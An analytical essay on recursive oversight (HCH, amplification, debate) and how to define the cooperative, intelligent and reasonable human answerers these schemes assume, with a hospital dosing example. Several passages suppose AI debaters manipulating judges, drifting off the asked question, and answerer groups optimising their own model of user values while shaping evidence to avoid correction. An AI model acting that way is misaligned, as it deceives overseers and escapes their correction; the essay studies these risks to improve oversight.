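# Cooperative, intelligent, reasonable: defining the human answerers that recursive oversight assumes

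## How recursive oversight uses human answers, and what it assumes about the humans

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to answer or check directly. A person or an AI system splits the hard question into easier ones, and keeps splitting them until each is small enough for somebody to answer or judge. These answers combine into an answer to the original question, which developers can use to train a system or check its work. The best-known versions, which date from 2016 to 2018, are HCH, an idealised process that nobody could build in full; amplification, a training method that approximates HCH; and debate, in which two AI models argue against each other before a human judge.

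Each method depends on an *answerer*, who is either a person who answers or judges one piece of the question or a model standing in for that person. The arguments that recursive oversight is safe assume that answerers are cooperative, intelligent and reasonable, but few authors define those words. Definitions matter because the methods are meant for cases in which nobody can check the final answer, so if the answerers lack these qualities, nobody later in the process is well placed to notice.

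### One question, split twice

Suppose a hospital asks a pharmacist whether to adopt a new rule for dosing a blood-thinning drug. The pharmacist has no time to read every study, talk to every ward and cost the change, so they split the question into three smaller ones: whether the new rule reduces harm to patients, whether ward staff can apply it without making more mistakes, and what it costs.

Another answerer takes the question about harm, finds that most of the evidence comes from one trial, and splits the question again. They ask whether the trial counted the bleeds and clots that matter, whether the difference between the old rule and the new one is larger than chance would produce, and whether the trial's two groups of patients were comparable at the start. The last question goes to an answerer who sees only a table of ages, weights, kidney function and earlier bleeds in the two groups,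 and does not know that a hospital is waiting for the answer. They write back that the groups were comparable except that patients on the new rule had somewhat healthier kidneys, which favours the new rule.

That answer goes back up to the answerer dealing with harm, who discounts the trial's result slightly. The pharmacist then reads that the rule probably helps, but by less than the trial reported, and recommends starting on two wards, though no one person has read all the evidence.

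In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", every answerer is a copy of the same person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined it in 2016 by imagining a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. If the pharmacist asks ten subquestions and each copy asks ten more, 111 copies work on the dosing rule, and if the pharmacist tends to misread tables of patient characteristics, all of them do.

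The recursion also has to stop somewhere, so the person must answer whatever questions they can and split only the rest into simpler ones. A pharmacist who instead forwarded each question unchanged would create an endless chain of copies doing the same, and would never get an answer.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea into a training procedure. A human, H, receives a question Q and asks a subquestion of X, the model being trained. X answers, H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H writes an answer to Q. The paper calls this pair Amplifyᴴ(X). X is then trained by supervised learning to predict the pair's answers.

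At the start X answers at random, so the pharmacist does everything alone. X learns to answer simple questions first, such as whether two columns of a table match. With that help the pharmacist can assess a whole trial, X learns to do so in one step, and the pharmacist moves on to harder questions. To save human time, another model, H′, learns to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and it produces the training data in the human's place.

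The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned them almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so Christiano and colleagues point out that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments also did not test the quality of human answerers.

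Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, observes that repeated imitation of this kind leads to the ideal, HCH, in the limit where X becomes a perfect predictor on every possible input. Reaching that limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Amplification needs everything from its human that HCH does, and it also has its own difficulties with learning.

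The human has a smaller job in debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each model is trained to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after hearing "Bali" might have felt sure of the answer because they had forgotten about passports.

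In the hospital's case, one model argues for the new dosing rule and cites the trial. The other says that the trial's groups differed. The first replies that the difference in kidney function was too small to matter, and the judge ends up looking at the same table that the answerer two levels down saw in the earlier version. The judge never hears about staffing or cost, because neither model expected to win on those points. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree when two strong opponents choose it. Their argument depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. It also depends on the judge, because the models will learn to sound confident if the judge rewards a confident tone.

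### An exact process with a person inside it

Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", or considered judgement, meaning what a person would conclude after as much thought and help as they could use. The mathematics comes from his earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*. In it, J is a function that takes a question and returns an answer. A person is given a question and a few days to work on it, during which they may write programs, run experiments, talk to friends, and ask J any question and get an immediate answer. R[J] is the function that returns whatever the person writes down at the end. If J = R[J], more thought with J's help would not change any answer, and J reflects the person's considered judgement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly at random.

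The equation defines R without reference to wisdom, values or good answers. Once the person, room, tools and number of days are fixed, R is a definite function, even if evaluating it would take a lot of computation. Christiano called HCH "easy to specify very precisely" in this sense in 2016.

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several, and some may be wrong. If a question leads to others that lead back to it, as happens when chess positions repeat, a wrong answer can end up supporting itself. Christiano's extreme case is a "virus", an answer that causes whoever reads it to give that same answer to their own question. A function that always returned the virus would satisfy J = R[J]. This problem doesn't arise when the questions get simpler at each step and end in something the person can answer unaided. The dosing question is of this kind because it ends in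 a table.

The equation does not show that the output is any good. In *Implementing our considered judgment* Christiano concedes that the quality of the answers depends on how the person produces them. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy, he writes, would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Yet the child's version of J satisfies the equation just as well as the pharmacist's. An adult with only a few seconds for each question would do badly too, so the time allowed matters as well as the person. Christiano hopes that adults with a few days to think have crossed some threshold, because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the reply, but fixed-point theorems cannot show whether people meet that condition.

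Amplification depends on the person even more clearly. Christiano and colleagues explain that a human has to take part because no outside measure of a good answer exists. The human implicitly defines the goal by how they combine the subanswers, and combining them usually involves value judgements as well as facts. If the pharmacist thinks a gap in kidney function is negligible, the trained system will learn to treat it as negligible too, and nothing in the training procedure counts this as a mistake.

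### Where the three words come from

Christiano attached a condition to HCH from the beginning. He wrote in 2016 that, in the best case, the versions someone could build would be as capable as the prediction or learning algorithm inside them, and aligned with the human's enlightened judgement. He added that this holds at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He did not define "suitably", but he noted a tension between capability and alignment: a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests. For example, a pharmacist who won't rely on any subanswer without redoing the work is very safe but nearly useless. An answerer can therefore be too prudent, and a definition would have to specify how much prudence is right.

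The three words now in use appear in *Epistemology of HCH*, a 2021 post in which Adam Shimi tries to sort out the different things researchers mean by HCH. Shimi writes that Christiano treats the human as a black box, so HCH's behaviour depends on what is guaranteed about that box. He lists the guarantees as "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable", and the quotation marks are his.

Christiano's posts defining considered judgement and HCH do not use the words "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable" together. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he imagines restricting the human to a set of inputs small enough that they can behave "reasonably" (his quotation marks) on all of them. He uses "cooperatively" when discussing attacks, which are messages that make an answerer stop behaving cooperatively. There it covers being honest, volunteering helpful information and following the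 instructions of the person at the other end of the conversation. He brings in intelligence mostly through the contrast with the four-year-old. The three-word phrase seems to be Shimi's summary of how Christiano writes. Shimi thanked Christiano for feedback on the post, which is some evidence that Christiano did not find the summary unfair, but it does not show that the phrase was his.

No original argument explains why "cooperative," "intelligent" and "reasonable" are each needed, so a reader has to infer their meanings from scattered usage. The three words also aren't synonymous with "prudent" and "wise." "Wise" could plausibly cover both intelligence and reasonableness, but neither "prudent" nor "wise" obviously covers cooperation, since a prudent and wise person might well decide to withhold something from a stranger.

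### Three readings of HCH, and the one that stalls

Shimi set out to separate the questions people ask about HCH. He first rejects the reading of HCH as a scientific explanation of considered judgement, because no one has access to real-world considered judgements to check it against. He then offers three readings that he thinks work.

One of them treats HCH as a philosophical account of considered judgement. People have intuitions about such judgement, for instance that it should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information. The task is to check whether HCH fits the intuitions that matter for aligning a question-answering system. Shimi gives an example adapted from an argument by Joe Collman, in which an altruistic answerer might ignore the question they were asked and answer a more important one. Considered judgement about a question is supposed to answer that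 question, so this would count against HCH as an account of it.

HCH can also serve as an intermediate alignment scheme. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that identifies a person's true wishes with the ones they would form if they were fully informed, could think for long enough and understood their own biases. That proposal doesn't explain how to build a system that pursues what people truly want. HCH gives engineers a structure they can try to approximate, although it leaves the implementation to methods like amplification and debate. Researchers can then study how close an approximation can get and what it requires. Shimi puts the experiments of Ought, a research organisation, in this category. Ought had people evaluate claims about film reviews while seeing only one step of the argument. Researchers doing this kind of work assume that HCH is worth approximating.

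The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, so one would ask which problems it can solve, with what resources and by which algorithms. Shimi calls the obstacle to this approach "the H in HCH". Theorems about Turing machines are possible because every step is exactly specified, but almost every step of HCH involves a human, whose behavior has no such specification.

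Shimi mentions two ways to proceed. One is to replace the human with an algorithm. Irving and colleagues did this for debate, using an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm as the judge (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as questions get longer). They obtained a complexity result that still frames newer work such as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). Abram Demski did something similar for HCH itself, recasting it as a kind of probabilistic machine that can answer questions about its own behaviour. This is respectable theory, but it leaves out the human. The debate theorem even lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem, which the hospital cannot do.

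An algorithm with a time limit is a poor model of a person in other ways too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a human overseer interprets it. "The groups were closely matched apart from kidney function" and "the patients on the new rule had healthier kidneys from the start" may both be true of the same table. A judge could lean towards the new dosing rule after reading the first and against it after reading the second, however much time they had.

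The other way is to treat the human as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns a possibly random answer, and to prove theorems from stated properties of the box. These properties have to be precise, but the ones given in the literature are "cooperative, intelligent, reasonable". In *Epistemology of HCH*, Shimi says, seemingly in passing and without argument, that formalising them is "arguably" just as hard as formalising good judgement or human values. If he is right, recursive oversight assumes the very thing it was supposed to help people obtain.

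### What a definition would be for

How precise a definition must be depends on its purpose, and it could have at least four purposes.

Theorists want an assumption about the human answerers that can serve as a premise in a proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and this one lists "good human input" among its key assumptions, meaning that the human judgements, or simulated ones, must reward correct answers reliably enough over the range of questions that reach a judge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a human checks an AI system's claims round by round, and the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through in each round and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Premises like these require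 no psychology, but the numbers for the people doing the judging have to come from outside the proof.

Finding out whether people meet the assumptions of recursive oversight requires testing people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued for such work, treating uncertainties about the people who answer as a research problem separate from machine learning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human participants and weaker AI models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The main finding is the one in the title, but the AI judges differed from one another. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that chance could explain (p = .068). A developer who replaces the human with a model therefore cannot assume that it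 responds to debate as people do, or as another model does.

The experimenters could score those judges because they knew the right answers, but nobody has an answer key for the dosing rule. A useful definition would name something that testers can measure on questions with known answers and reasonably expect to persist on questions without them.

A third use is hiring. Hubinger writes that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on the specific humans in it and the policy they follow. He adds that only the sort of person who provides the training data needs to be able to break hard tasks into easier ones, not an arbitrary untrained person. That makes the problem easier, since a hospital could restrict the work to pharmacists who have passed an examination in trial statistics. A selection rule has to be easy to apply before the person starts work. Whoever uses it does not have to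 know why the people it selects are good at the job, so the rule may be of little use to a theorist.

Finally, a developer may want a target for training. In amplification, the model H′ is trained to copy whatever H does, including mistakes. A developer who wants the model to be better than the person needs a definition that separates what it should copy from what it should leave out. The target must also specify the questions on which the model should imitate a good answerer. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano points out that a predictor trained on random questions could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still fail on every question anyone cares about, because almost all random questions are gibberish. He proposes training on the kinds of question that come up while answering other questions.

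All four uses require that any definition of a cooperative, intelligent or reasonable answerer say more than "whatever makes the answers good". Suppose a reasonable answerer is defined as one whose answers lead the hospital to the right decision about dosing. An argument that used this definition as a premise would assume its own conclusion. A tester, or someone hiring pharmacists or training a model to replace them, could apply the definition only if they already knew the right decision.

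A reasonable answerer could instead be defined as one who agrees with a panel of three trial statisticians on at least 95 of 100 tables comparing patient groups. This definition passes the check because someone could use it and find out whether it holds. It may still be a bad definition, since the statisticians could share a blind spot and the next table could be unlike those 100.

The premise that Buhl and colleagues use is a closer case because it mentions correct answers. Those are answers to the small questions that reach the judge, while the conclusion concerns the behaviour of the whole system. The premise therefore has real content wherever a small question has a right answer that does not depend on the judge. One such question is whether two groups of patients had similar kidney function. A dosing rule will also depend on whether fewer clots are worth a few more serious bleeds, and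 that question may have no such answer. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgements.

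## What it means for an answerer to be cooperative

The word "cooperative" could describe what an answerer wants, whom they obey or how they behave, and each reading leads to a different definition.

Game theory offers a definition based on what people want. In a *team game*, all players receive the same payoff, so nobody can gain at anyone else's expense. An answerer is cooperative in this sense if they rank every outcome as the asker does. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which models a person working with a robot, is a team game. As Nayebi (2025) explains in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, the two share the person's reward function, though the robot does not know it at first.

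An answerer could instead count as cooperative if they follow the asker's instructions. Debate relies on this kind of cooperation, because its training works as intended only if the judge follows the instruction they are given.

Christiano's account includes honesty and volunteering useful information as well as obedience. In a long chain of questions, an answerer owes this behaviour to the next answerer up rather than to the hospital. His list ends in "etc.", so he may not have meant it as a full definition.

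### Three definitions applied to one table of patients

If the answerer who sees only the table comparing the trial's two groups of patients notices the gap in kidney function, what they should write back depends on the definition of "cooperative."

| Situation | Shares the asker's payoff | Follows instructions | Christiano's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The asker wants to know only whether the groups matched on age and weight | Mentions the gap if that would improve the decision | Leaves the gap out | Answers the question and mentions the gap |
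| The asker wants every difference, but the answerer expects them to overreact to this one | Leaves the gap out | Reports the gap | Reports the gap |
| The asker says to call the gap negligible, and the answerer disagrees | Refuses if patients would suffer | Calls the gap negligible | Must choose between honesty and obedience |

The payoff definition permits deception whenever the answerer thinks it would do good, which is a serious defect in recursive oversight, where people combine answers they have no time to check. If the pharmacist knows that answerers may slant their replies for the patients' benefit, the pharmacist has to work out what each answerer wanted them to believe. The definition also gives little guidance to an answerer who doesn't know that a hospital is waiting and so can't tell which reply would help it. Finally, copies of one person don't automatically share a payoff,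 since two copies of a selfish pharmacist would each want the bonus for themselves.

Obedience is easier to check, but it works well only if the asker knows what to ask. Someone who asks about age and weight but doesn't think to ask about kidneys will get answers that are correct but don't help.

Christiano's account handles both of those cases better. It has no rule for conflicts between its parts, although ranking honesty above obedience would settle the one in the last row of the table. It requires knowledge as well as goodwill, because an answerer can't volunteer the gap in kidney function without knowing that kidneys affect how a blood thinner works. An advantage of this definition is that an experimenter could test it by planting an important fact in a table, asking about something else, and counting how many answerers mention the fact. A theorist would probably still prefer the payoff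 definition, which fits in one equation.

### A judge who wants the best for the world

Shimi's example of an altruistic answerer who drops the question for a more important one comes from Joe Collman, who set out the argument in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. It concerns a debate judge who is a consequentialist, meaning someone who chooses actions by their results. Collman's argument has five steps:

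1. For this judge the implicit question is always "Which decision would be best for the world according to my values?"
2. If the stakes are high enough, the judge will act on that question and disregard the instruction to pick the best answer.
3. The stakes are always high when the debaters play optimally, because the best information they could offer is worth a huge amount.
4. That information usually has nothing to do with the question under debate.
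5. The judge has already read the information before choosing a winner, but the choice also trains the models. A debater can therefore persuade the judge to reward the information so that future debates will produce more of it.

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes an action people could take immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. Bob could have written "4" first, but debates limit the length of answers, and Collman expects optimal debaters to use none of that space to answer most questions if they have something much more valuable to offer.

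The same thing could happen in the hospital. One model discusses the trial of the new dosing rule, while the other describes a cheap change to handwashing that would save ten times as many patients. A judge who cares about patients might well choose the second model, but the hospital would still not know how to dose the blood thinner.

This judge is fully cooperative by the payoff definition, provided the hospital cares about patients as much as the judge does. The judge has disobeyed only if the instruction was to choose the best answer to the question. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who decides which debater gave "the most true, useful information", and their sample instruction also asks for the most useful true thing. Read literally, neither wording requires the information to be about the question. A developer who wants answers to the questions they ask would have to say so, and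 Collman argues that judges may not follow even a clear instruction.

Collman is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play with human consequentialist judges. He is less sure about practice, where he is 70% confident that he has not overlooked a trivial fix and that the problem is too serious to ignore safely. He does not claim that debate would be misaligned in the limit of infinite training, and a system that always supplied the most valuable information would be welcome.

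He worries about the period before then, when he expects models to drift gradually away from the question, first clarifying it, then extending it, then adding other material and finally ignoring it. Developers could then no longer steer the training by choosing what to ask, or protect themselves by asking only questions on which they expect honest answers to win. Debaters would also have more room to exploit a judge's weakness for schemes to save the world. Collman guesses that the trouble could start soon after a system becomes better than its users at working out which question they should ask next.

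One commenter objected that the judge can use both answers whichever one wins. The commenter would probably mark "4" as correct and still read Bob's answer with great interest. Collman agreed that the judge keeps the information either way, but replied that the reason to reward Bob is the effect on later answers. He compared the debate to a conversation in a burning building. In the analogy, someone asks when to have lunch, Bob suggests one o'clock, and Alice says that the building is on fire. A judge who rewards Alice encourages the models to report the next danger too, and Collman doubts that many people would reward Bob for the lunch suggestion.

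The commenter's second objection is harder to answer. If it would be bad for debate to work like this, a rational judge could see that and refuse to go along. So either rewarding the other answer does no harm, or the judge has been irrational or manipulated. Collman replied that developers couldn't tell these cases apart. If well-behaved models sometimes ignore the question for good reasons, a model that ignores it no longer stands out as misbehaving. This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion more modest, since the harm is now that developers lose a warning sign.

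The lunch example also makes the argument look stronger than it is for ordinary debates. Unlike a fire, a debater's plan to prevent human extinction is neither urgent nor easy to confirm, so a cautious judge might mark it down. Collman says he is much less clear about what debaters would do if they were highly capable but not optimal.

Developers could look for a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences. Collman calls this imaginary judge "Kant 2.0" and sees two difficulties. A skilled debater might argue the judge out of their principles, and if nobody could, Collman would not want a system built on the judge's values. The second difficulty seems overstated. An examiner who finds a report of a crime in an exam script can call the police and still give no marks for it, and few people would think worse of the examiner's values. But the examiner cannot encourage later candidates to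 report crimes, which is the effect that Collman's judge cares about.

Collman thinks that limiting debates to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions would remove the problem in practice. But users might then need twenty questions to reach one useful answer, and sometimes the only safe response to a question is to point out that it rests on a misunderstanding.

### When cooperative people make an uncooperative group

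Even if every answerer meets Christiano's definition and nobody sends them an attack (a message that would make them stop cooperating), Christiano does not think it follows that the group will cooperate with the person it serves. He calls this an important open question and describes two ways the group could go wrong.

One is selection among the ideas and habits that spread through the group. Suppose thousands of copies of the pharmacist write summaries of trials, and each copy borrows phrasing from summaries that earlier readers accepted without further questions. Readers accept some phrasings because they are clear and others because they discourage questions, and both kinds spread. After enough rounds, the group may be full of summaries that are very good at ending discussion, even though no copy intends to mislead anyone. Christiano thinks patterns selected like this could even come to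 act as powerful optimisers with aims of their own.

The other is a series of innocent steps that add up to harmful optimisation. An answerer asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Although each answerer has replied honestly, the group is now pursuing its own description of what the user wants, and it has no particular reason to accept correction from the user. If the description of the hospital's values were "as few bleeds as possible", the best behaviour might be to recommend doses too low to prevent clots, and to present the evidence so that the pharmacist does not object.

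Christiano expects that pooling answers and protecting the group against attacks would probably deal with selection. He is less comfortable about harmful optimisation, because avoiding it requires the human to do something more than "being sensible". The human has to know which kinds of optimisation make a group resist correction, and has to avoid setting them off. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but he mostly pins his hopes on future theoretical work. So for a group to be cooperative, its members need a piece of knowledge that nobody yet has in full. (Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, has a related objection about philosophical errors.)

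John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary organisations. In his experience most people in bureaucracies mean well, but bureaucracies fail anyway. He blames a shortage of good *interfaces*, or ways of dividing a problem so that people can work on the parts separately. Good new interfaces are hard to invent, and giving everyone the same unselfish values does not make inventing them easier.

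The dosing question shows how dividing a question can fail. Suppose the new rule requires nurses to adjust each dose after a kidney test. One answerer finds that the rule is safe when nurses apply it correctly. Another finds that nurses make mistakes on only 2% of doses. Because the pharmacist put harm and workload into separate questions, neither asks whether the mistakes fall mostly on patients with weak kidneys, for whom a wrong dose is most dangerous. Yet both answerers are honest, follow instructions and pass on everything that seems useful.

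Wentworth adds two difficulties that more staff cannot solve. A person who lacks the background to tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who else has that background, so they cannot safely delegate the choice. And if the top-level question doesn't express what the asker meant, nobody lower down has anything to check it against.

Another participant replied that HCH differs from a bureaucracy because its members all have the same values and nobody expects it to be efficient. It could therefore spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams criticising one another's work as scientists do. The participant saw no strong reason to expect HCH to give a wrong answer rather than admit its limits. Wentworth responded that all of this assumes a person who knows which checks to run. He argued that if the answer to every problem is that the humans will handle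 it, the scheme depends on a "giant unstated list" of things they must do, and somebody should write that list down first. The other participant agreed that there is such a list, but said that HCH relies on a human because nobody can write it.

That exchange is central to defining a good answerer. Wentworth's evidence is weak in one respect, because it comes from his own work in growing organisations, where people also compete for pay and promotion. Nobody has run a large organisation of copies of one careful person, so nobody knows how much of the trouble would remain. But the mistake about kidneys and nurses doesn't depend on competition for promotion, and the copies could easily make it.

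### What agreement costs when everyone wants to agree

Nayebi's 2025 paper tries to measure how hard it is to align agents even when they are "highly capable and motivated to cooperate". It concludes that the difficulty grows with the number of agents and the number of things they must agree on. The current version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), keeps the same model and adds stronger results.

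The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. For each task there are D possible states of the world, and a function *f* gives each state a score between 0 and 1. In the hospital, one task might be to score the dosing rule for safety and another to score it for cost. The agents start with their own beliefs about which state is the real one, exchange messages and update. They have reached agreement when, for every task and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

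Pr( |Eᵢ[*f*] − Eₖ[*f*]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ.

Here Eᵢ[*f*] is the score that agent *i* expects given everything they have learned, ε is the largest gap that counts as agreement, and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

The assumptions favor agreement. Every agent reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule and has unlimited computing power. Messages arrive without errors, no agent misreports anything, and all the agents know what kinds of information the others can receive. Nayebi also notes that the human has every reason to collaborate, since the AI is trying to match a function the human already prefers. If agreement is hard to reach under these assumptions, it should be at least as hard among real people and machines.

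Nayebi's general lower bound is Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, which means that for some tasks and starting beliefs, every way of communicating takes at least a constant multiple of MN² log(1/ε) bits. The proof begins with two agents who each hold a private number and must agree on a scaled sum of the two. If one of them sends *t* bits about their number, the chance of agreement is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ, so to agree with probability 1 − δ, *t* must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, they need at least six bits. Nayebi then multiplies by the number of pairs, which grows as N², and by the number of tasks, M.

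Multiplying by the number of pairs is questionable because it assumes that every pair must settle its difference separately. In the proof's own example, one agent could collect all the numbers and send everybody the total, which takes about 2N short messages. The growth with the number of tasks does not depend on this multiplication. Nayebi also treats that growth as more important, calling having too many objectives "the surest route to inefficiency".

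Agreement is always possible in the model. Nayebi gives a procedure that reaches it after a number of messages of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). But D, the number of possible states, can be enormous. If forty yes-or-no facts about a patient matter to the dose, there are about a trillion possible states. A stronger lower bound multiplies D by the distance between the agents' original beliefs, though it covers only procedures in which each message shifts beliefs by a limited amount and the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs. Copies of one pharmacist would avoid this term because they would start with the same beliefs, but a team of different specialists would not.

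The figures become enormous for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi considers two such agents with the same starting beliefs, a single task and very loose standards (ε = δ = ½), who must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. The number of steps his procedure could need is a one followed by about 19 trillion zeros. But this is an upper bound for one procedure, and he does not prove that these two agents have no faster one.

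The model describes how agents reach agreement and doesn't address whether they agree on the right score. Nayebi presents amplification and debate as special cases of it, yet neither requires everybody to agree about everything. For example, the answerer with the table of patients doesn't need an opinion on what the new rule costs. Splitting a question saves communication because most answerers don't need to know most of the problem, but somebody has to decide which facts they still need to share. In the hospital, that person would have to realise that kidney function matters to the question about nurses' mistakes as well as to the one about the trial.

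## What it means for an answerer to be intelligent enough

A pharmacist needs ability as well as goodwill to notice that kidney function matters to two subquestions at once. Complexity theorists measure this ability by the problems an answerer could solve in a reasonable time. Christiano instead compares the answerers' combined knowledge with that of the AI system they supervise.

### The human as an algorithm with a time limit

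Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves every question of length n in at most nᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number such as 2 or 3. The judge H in the debate theorem of Irving and colleagues is an algorithm of this kind.

On its own, H can answer only questions in P, but models can extend this range without making H any more intelligent. If a model proposes solutions and H checks them, the pair can handle NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For example, a ward manager can quickly confirm that a staff rota breaks no rules, even if the rota took weeks to find. Adding a second model that looks for objections extends the range further, and each further round may extend it again. If the number of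 rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way but its time is not.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. She also states how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to one that is. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about a hundred rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime, yet Alice can beat a perfect opponent only by giving the right total.

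Hubinger applied the same method to other schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that a human can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder. A scheme *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the human could follow some strategy under which any perfectly trained model would give the right answers. With an improvement that he published soon afterwards, his results include these:

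| Scheme | Class | Problems in the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model to imitate one person | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification with weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Checkable in exponential time, given a solution |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | Solvable by any program that always finishes |

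In weak HCH, the copies exchange ordinary text, which must be short enough for a person to read. Strong HCH also allows pointers, which are references to passages of any length that may contain further pointers. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the opponent's earlier answers. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be more capable than the table shows.

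### A proof with one clerk for each step

The proof for weak HCH treats the person as a clerk. It starts with any problem in EXP and a Turing machine that solves it, say within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The machine has a long tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. For each internal state and symbol under the head, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

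The person with the original question asks what state the machine is in after the last step and answers yes or no accordingly. A copy asked about step i asks what state the machine was in at step i − 1, which symbol was under the head, and which symbols were on the squares to its left and right. The copy then looks up the rule and writes down the new state and the symbol now under the head. Other copies, asked about squares further away, ask how the head moved and what that square held one step earlier. Everybody knows how the machine starts, so copies can answer questions about step 0 without help. If all the answers about one step are right, the answers about the next step are right too, and so is the final answer.

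Each copy handles only a few symbols, the original question and a step number of about 31 digits. In Hubinger's first proof, each copy passed the whole tape to the next. This works only when the tape is short enough to read, so the proof gave PSPACE. With pointers, the copies can pass on a tape too long for any of them to read, and the scheme reaches R. The person does much the same job in all three proofs, looking up one row of a table, and the differences come from how the copies share information.

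*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge's job smaller still. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of m elementary logic operations, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which encode Bob's pointer and Alice's values for one operation and its two inputs. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, so by this standard almost anybody is intelligent enough to judge a debate.

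### What the clerk leaves out

These proofs start from a problem that someone has already written a program for, but no one has written a program that decides whether a gap in kidney function is small enough to ignore. The debate theorem still holds if H can ask a human oracle such questions. But it then takes the oracle's answers as given, so it can't show whether the person answering is intelligent enough.

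Complexity classes are also a poor measure of what one person can do, because they describe how difficulty grows with a problem's size, while people run out of time and patience at some particular size. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that they could solve any satisfiability problem (finding values that make a list of logical conditions all true) with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability in general is among the hardest problems in NP. The same commenter could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

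Another commenter objected to the assumption of perfectly trained models. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and PSPACE contains such problems, then nobody can build the models that these proofs describe, and safety arguments about them do not cover any real system. The reply was that knowing what would happen with perfect training is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges with unlimited data gives some reason to trust it. That is a good reason to prefer one scheme to another when deciding what to study, but a hospital with an imperfect model can't use it to work out how far wrong the model's answers might be.

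### When the AI system's advantage is what it has learned

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* disputes the assumption that an AI system's advantage over people is mainly computational. According to a widely held thesis in computer science, a quantum version of the Turing machine can efficiently simulate every physical computer. If so, even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An AI system's advantage would then come mostly from having learned facts that people have not.

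This argument rules out only one kind of computational advantage. A machine can still multiply a trillion numbers when a person can't, even though the problem is in P. But the paper is right that earlier theorems cover debaters who already know how to win, but not how debaters learn to win.

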